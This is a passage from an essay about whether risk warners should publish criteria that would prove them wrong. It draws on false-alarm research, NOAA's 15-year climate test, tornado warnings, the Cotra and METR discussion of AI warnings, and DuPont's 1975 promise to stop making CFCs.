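Places with many false alarms may also differ in other ways, but an experiment can rule out those differences as the explanation. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, randomly gave British participants accurate or error-prone forecasts of extreme seasons. Members of a group that had false alarms in about half of the seasons then spent fewer points on protection when they received a warning. But the probability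 stated in the forecast affected spending more than the record of errors did. The participants risked only points in an online game, so the result may not apply to people deciding whether to leave home.

False alarms therefore probably reduce trust somewhat, but less than many warners fear. None of these studies examined a warner who withdrew a warning under a rule published beforehand. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises that transparency can reduce scepticism, which suggests that withdrawing a warning this way would damage trust less than withdrawing it without explanation.

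### How opponents used a climate criterion

A precise criterion for being wrong gives opponents something to quote. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) published one in *State of the Climate in 2008* (2009), which compared recent temperatures with climate simulations. Decades without warming were common in the simulations, but periods of 15 years or more without warming were so rare that observing one would conflict with the expected rate of warming. Pielke (2009), in *NOAA explains global temperature*, quoted the passage in full, including the condition that scientists first adjust the temperatures for El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that briefly raises temperatures worldwide.

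Climate sceptics later used the 15-year limit without that condition. Net Zero Watch's *No Global Warming For 15 Years* cited it alongside an email in which the climatologist Phil Jones wrote that the lack of an upward trend would have to last 15 years "before we get worried". In October 2012, MPR News' *British Met Office refutes “misleading” claim “Global Warming stopped 16 years ago”* reported on an article that counted from 1997. A very strong El Niño began that year, so starting there produced the distortion that the adjustment would have removed. The article also conceded that the same data showed slight warming if the series ended in 2010.

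The sceptics were entitled to hold NOAA to its test, but they applied a different one. Even a failed test would have shown only that the warming projected by the models was too fast, not that carbon dioxide has no effect. Temperatures have since reached new records. NOAA could have made its test harder to misuse by putting the adjustment in the same sentence as the 15 years and naming the data series to be used.

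### What audiences reward

In his research for *Expert Political Judgment*, Philip Tetlock found that the experts best known to the media tended to be less accurate than their obscure colleagues. Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, note that the less accurate hedgehogs were far more likely to call something "certain" or "impossible", which also makes them easier to quote. Fame may itself make experts less accurate by drawing them into subjects they know less well.

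The economist Robin Hanson argued in a reply to Gardner and Tetlock that audiences want pundits who are entertaining, impressive and easy to classify. A reporter had told him that a large media company in Washington dropped a project to record pundits' accuracy, supposedly because readers weren't interested. This is only an anecdote, but it fits the finding that climate forecasts that admitted uncertainty had fewer search results.

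Warners who say what would prove them wrong admit that they are uncertain, so they may get less attention. A campaign group that does this could also lose donors and members to a rival that sounds surer, and if the disconfirming finding appears, the group loses its reason to exist. This is an inference from how audiences treat pundits, since none of this evidence measures donations or membership.

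### Targets and blame

If a warner names a high benchmark score as an early sign of a risk, AI companies have a reason to train for the benchmark, which can raise the score more than the ability it is meant to measure. Suppose this raises the probability of seeing the sign to 90% if the warning is right and 70% if it is wrong. Seeing the sign would then raise confidence in the warning from 20% to only 24%, instead of 40%. A warner who foresees this may prefer not to name the benchmark.

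Even when nobody games a measure, pressure to improve it can worsen another. Lim and colleagues describe a growing emphasis on reducing false tornado alarms. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that the share of warnings that were false alarms fell from 73% to 70% between 2011 and 2015, while the share of tornadoes that forecasters warned about fell from 75% to 58%.

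Fear of blame also keeps warners from naming reassuring findings. After the L'Aquila trial, officials know that a court may punish them for telling people to relax. If an official stands down too early, the victims know whom to accuse, but the harm from needless alarm is spread over many people who may never add it up. Hanson sees a similar motive inside companies, where managers avoid recording doubts about a project because people often look for scapegoats when a project fails.

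A published rule can also protect people from blame. An official who lowers a volcano alert once the agreed conditions are met can point to the rule, especially if outside experts approved it. Without a rule, the official seems to be taking a risk on their own judgment.

### Warners who do not know what to look for

Some warners name no early signs because they can't identify useful ones. Scientists who worried about the ozone layer in the 1970s expected it to thin gradually. In 1985, British researchers discovered a hole over Antarctica, and its size and speed surprised the scientists who had given the earlier warnings. An honest warner in 1975 could not have listed it as a sign, yet it did more than any predicted sign to make governments act.

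A warner's response to other people's suggestions can help show whether the warner doesn't know what sign to name or is evading the question. A warner who doesn't know can still say what research might reveal a sign, as Mercer did when he asked for satellite monitoring, and should welcome a good criterion from a critic. One who rejects every proposal without offering a better one is probably being evasive.

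AI makes the problem harder because signs go out of date quickly. In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) cites METR's trial in which AI tools from early 2025 slowed programmers down. When METR tried to study tools from later that year, people dropped out or changed which tasks they submitted because they didn't want to work without AI. A warner who had promised to act on the second study would have had no usable result. Criteria about AI therefore need an expiry date and a rule for replacing a test that stops working.

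Cotra worries more that scientific standards are too slow for the pace of AI. She compares science to a court that excludes useful evidence to reach conclusions people can share. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide emissions in 1896, about 80 years before scientists reached a consensus. She writes that with AI, such caution has "a serious chance of getting us killed". She still defends this caution because she thinks looser standards would be more likely to produce vaccine bans than good AI rules.

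She hopes a consensus can form quickly, partly as people see whose predictions come true. That gives warners a good reason to publish dated predictions now, since a prediction can build trust years before the science is settled. But she calls this only "a shot" and gives no probability. A reader asked in the comments how likely she thinks it is.

### Whether silence should count against a warner

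If saying what would prove them wrong carries little risk for honest warners but a lot for bluffers, not saying it is evidence of bluffing. Suppose 60% of warners with a sound case would publish such a criterion, but only 10% of those without one would. A reader who starts with even odds that a warner has a sound case should lower that to 31% on finding no criterion. The pressure to publish can also grow as warners with the best cases do so, because those who haven't then look worse on average and more of them have a reason to publish.

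The argument often fails because committing carries risks for honest warners. If hostile quotation, lost attention and fear of blame deter all but 15% of those with a sound case, silence lowers a reader's estimate that the case is sound only from 50% to 49%. None of the ten prominent AI warnings examined earlier included a measurable disconfirming finding, so the lack of one in an eleventh would be very weak evidence. A warner may also be silent because nobody asked what would prove the warning wrong.

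Hanson wants to change expectations so that refusing to define a disagreement and bet on it becomes shameful. He compares this to punctuality, which took hold where people remembered who was late and thought less of them. But shame would also encourage bluffers to offer criteria so vague that nobody can tell when the evidence has met them.

### DuPont's promise

One of the best-known commitments came from DuPont, a company that denied a risk. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, said in a New York Times advertisement on 30 June 1975 that it was "prepared to stop production of the offending compounds" if "reputable evidence" showed a health hazard from ozone loss. *Du Pont*, a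 hostile case study by Greenpeace, quotes the advertisement.

DuPont's promise named no measurement, judge or deadline. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how the company helped pay for research into the theory while urging politicians to wait for the results. In 1980 it helped organise an industry alliance against further regulation. The evidence then favoured the company for a time, as reports by the National Academy of Sciences cut the expected ozone loss from 10–15% to 2–4%. DuPont stopped funding its search for substitutes.

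The Antarctic hole revived the issue. In 1986 DuPont's scientists calculated that growing CFC production would significantly reduce ozone, and the company supported an international limit. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required a 50% cut. Soon afterwards, aircraft measurements linked the hole to chlorine.

Early in 1988, three US senators reminded DuPont of its promise. On 4 March its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied that the company stood by the commitment but that the science did "not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". Later that month an international panel, which included a DuPont scientist, reported that ozone had fallen by 1.7% to 3% over the northern hemisphere. The following week, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs entirely.

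The announcement had no end date. In 1991 DuPont moved its deadline for ending production up to 1996, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991). The new deadline was more than 20 years after the promise.

It is hard to know how much the promise mattered. DuPont officials said the senators' letter had not influenced them. But the Los Angeles Times article *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* noted that when the officials visited several senators to explain the decision, they left out Robert Stafford, who had instigated the letter. Maxwell and Briscoe emphasise money. CFCs had become barely profitable, and DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much once regulation created a market for them. A company representative told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week, which may be true because DuPont had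 already worked out its commercial interests in 1986.

The case is therefore weak evidence that a promise can make a company give up a valuable product, but better evidence that a promise gives outsiders leverage. Heckert had to say publicly that the evidence fell short, which left him little room to back out of the promise when the panel reported later that month.

A more exact promise might not have stopped production any sooner. If DuPont had agreed to stop once scientists measured a 1% ozone loss over the northern hemisphere, it could have kept making CFCs until 1988 without breaking its word. Nearly all the CFCs released by the early 1970s were still in the atmosphere, so waiting for measured damage guaranteed more damage later. A criterion based on an earlier step, such as finding the destructive form of chlorine in the stratosphere, could have left more time to act.

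### Making commitments safer

A third-party registry, like those for medical trials, would preserve a criterion's full wording, so anyone could check whether a critic had left out a condition, but the registry alone wouldn't make people care. Funders could help by requiring every applicant who warns of a risk to file a criterion. Filing one would then not make a group look less certain than its rivals.

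Warners can deal more directly with hostile quotation by agreeing on criteria with their critics. Gardner and Tetlock imagine both sides of a policy debate specifying what evidence would settle it and when they would say "I was wrong". If climate sceptics had accepted NOAA's adjustment beforehand and said what renewed warming would mean for their own view, they would have had as much to lose as the scientists. But an arbiter whom both sides trust is hard to find, and a critic who benefits from the dispute can refuse to take part.

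Prizes could reward warners for a clear criterion when they publish it, whatever happens later. This would offset some of the lost attention and make it easier for warners to back down later. Judges would have to score how much each criterion could change a reasonable person's mind, or warners would win by naming signs that were almost certain to appear.

Graded retreat is the most effective way to reduce the 4% risk of standing down before a real hazard. In the example, the sign's absence lowers the warner's credence in the hazard from 20% to 6.7%, which still justifies some warning. A fully effective precaution was worth up to a fifth of the loss it would prevent, and is now worth up to a fifteenth. The warner could therefore stop calling for the most expensive measures and keep asking for cheap ones, such as monitoring. The experiment by Hembach-Stunden and colleagues supports this approach,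 because people kept responding to stated probabilities even after many false alarms.

A warner who retreats by degrees can retreat too little to matter, so the original commitment has to include the new credence. Graded retreat also suits some demands better than others. A group that wants a complete ban on a technology can't scale that demand down in proportion to its credence, but it can state in advance the credence at which it would accept licensing or inspections instead.
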